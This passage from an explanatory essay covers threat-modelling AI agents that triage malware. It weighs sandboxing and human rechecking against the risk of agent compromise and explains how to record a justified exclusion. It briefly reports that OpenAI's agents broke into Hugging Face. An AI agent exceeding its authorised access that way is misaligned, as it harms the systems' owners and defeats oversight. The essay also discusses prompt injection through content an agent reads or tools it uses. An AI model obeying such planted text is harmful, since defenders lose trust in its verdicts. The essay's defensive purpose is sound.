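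Delay is also a security problem. In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, and he expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Chismon's NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems all political. A precaution that requires three people's agreement adds to the defenders' disadvantage.

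But 42 hours may be a small loss compared with the harm an intruder could do in a month, and the analyst doesn't have to check every report equally closely. Some precautions even save time. Anthropic found that running Claude Code's commands in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent could work inside the sandbox without asking.

Low privilege is the other common reason for leaving agent compromise out of a threat model. Unit 42 considers agents with read-only access a significantly smaller threat than agents that can make changes, and this is right when the concern is an attacker hijacking the agent's actions. The argument is weaker for malware triage, because a read-only agent still produces the verdict.

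Official advice does not settle the matter. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses. These positions are compatible if a team judges each task separately. Sorting files for a person to decide on can be low-risk, but closing cases is not. Examining an unknown program alongside evidence from other cases is hard to call non-sensitive under either document.

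David C says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions. This is milder than the AI Now Institute's advice against using such agents in defence, because it lets an organisation decide whether to accept a risk it has measured and limited.

Treating the threat model and the precautions as separate decisions resolves part of the disagreement. Listing a possible compromise takes a minute, while isolation and rechecking take hours every month. The analyst can list all three kinds every time and still decide that one does not justify further work.

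### Recording an exclusion

A team can reasonably exclude one kind of compromise from the threat model if attackers cannot write what the agent reads or alter its tools, or if success would give them nothing of value. The reason should be a checkable fact about the system, such as the lack of a network connection. A low injection success rate in a test is a poor reason because an attacker can retry. Telling the agent to ignore hostile text is an equally poor reason, and the NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone.

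The entry for the disposable machine could exclude credential theft because the machine has no network connection and no stored keys. It would name the person who confirms this each time the machine's template changes, and state that the exclusion ends if anyone adds a plug-in that needs the internet. The entry would still list false reports as a threat and name the person who checks a clean verdict before the employee gets the program back.
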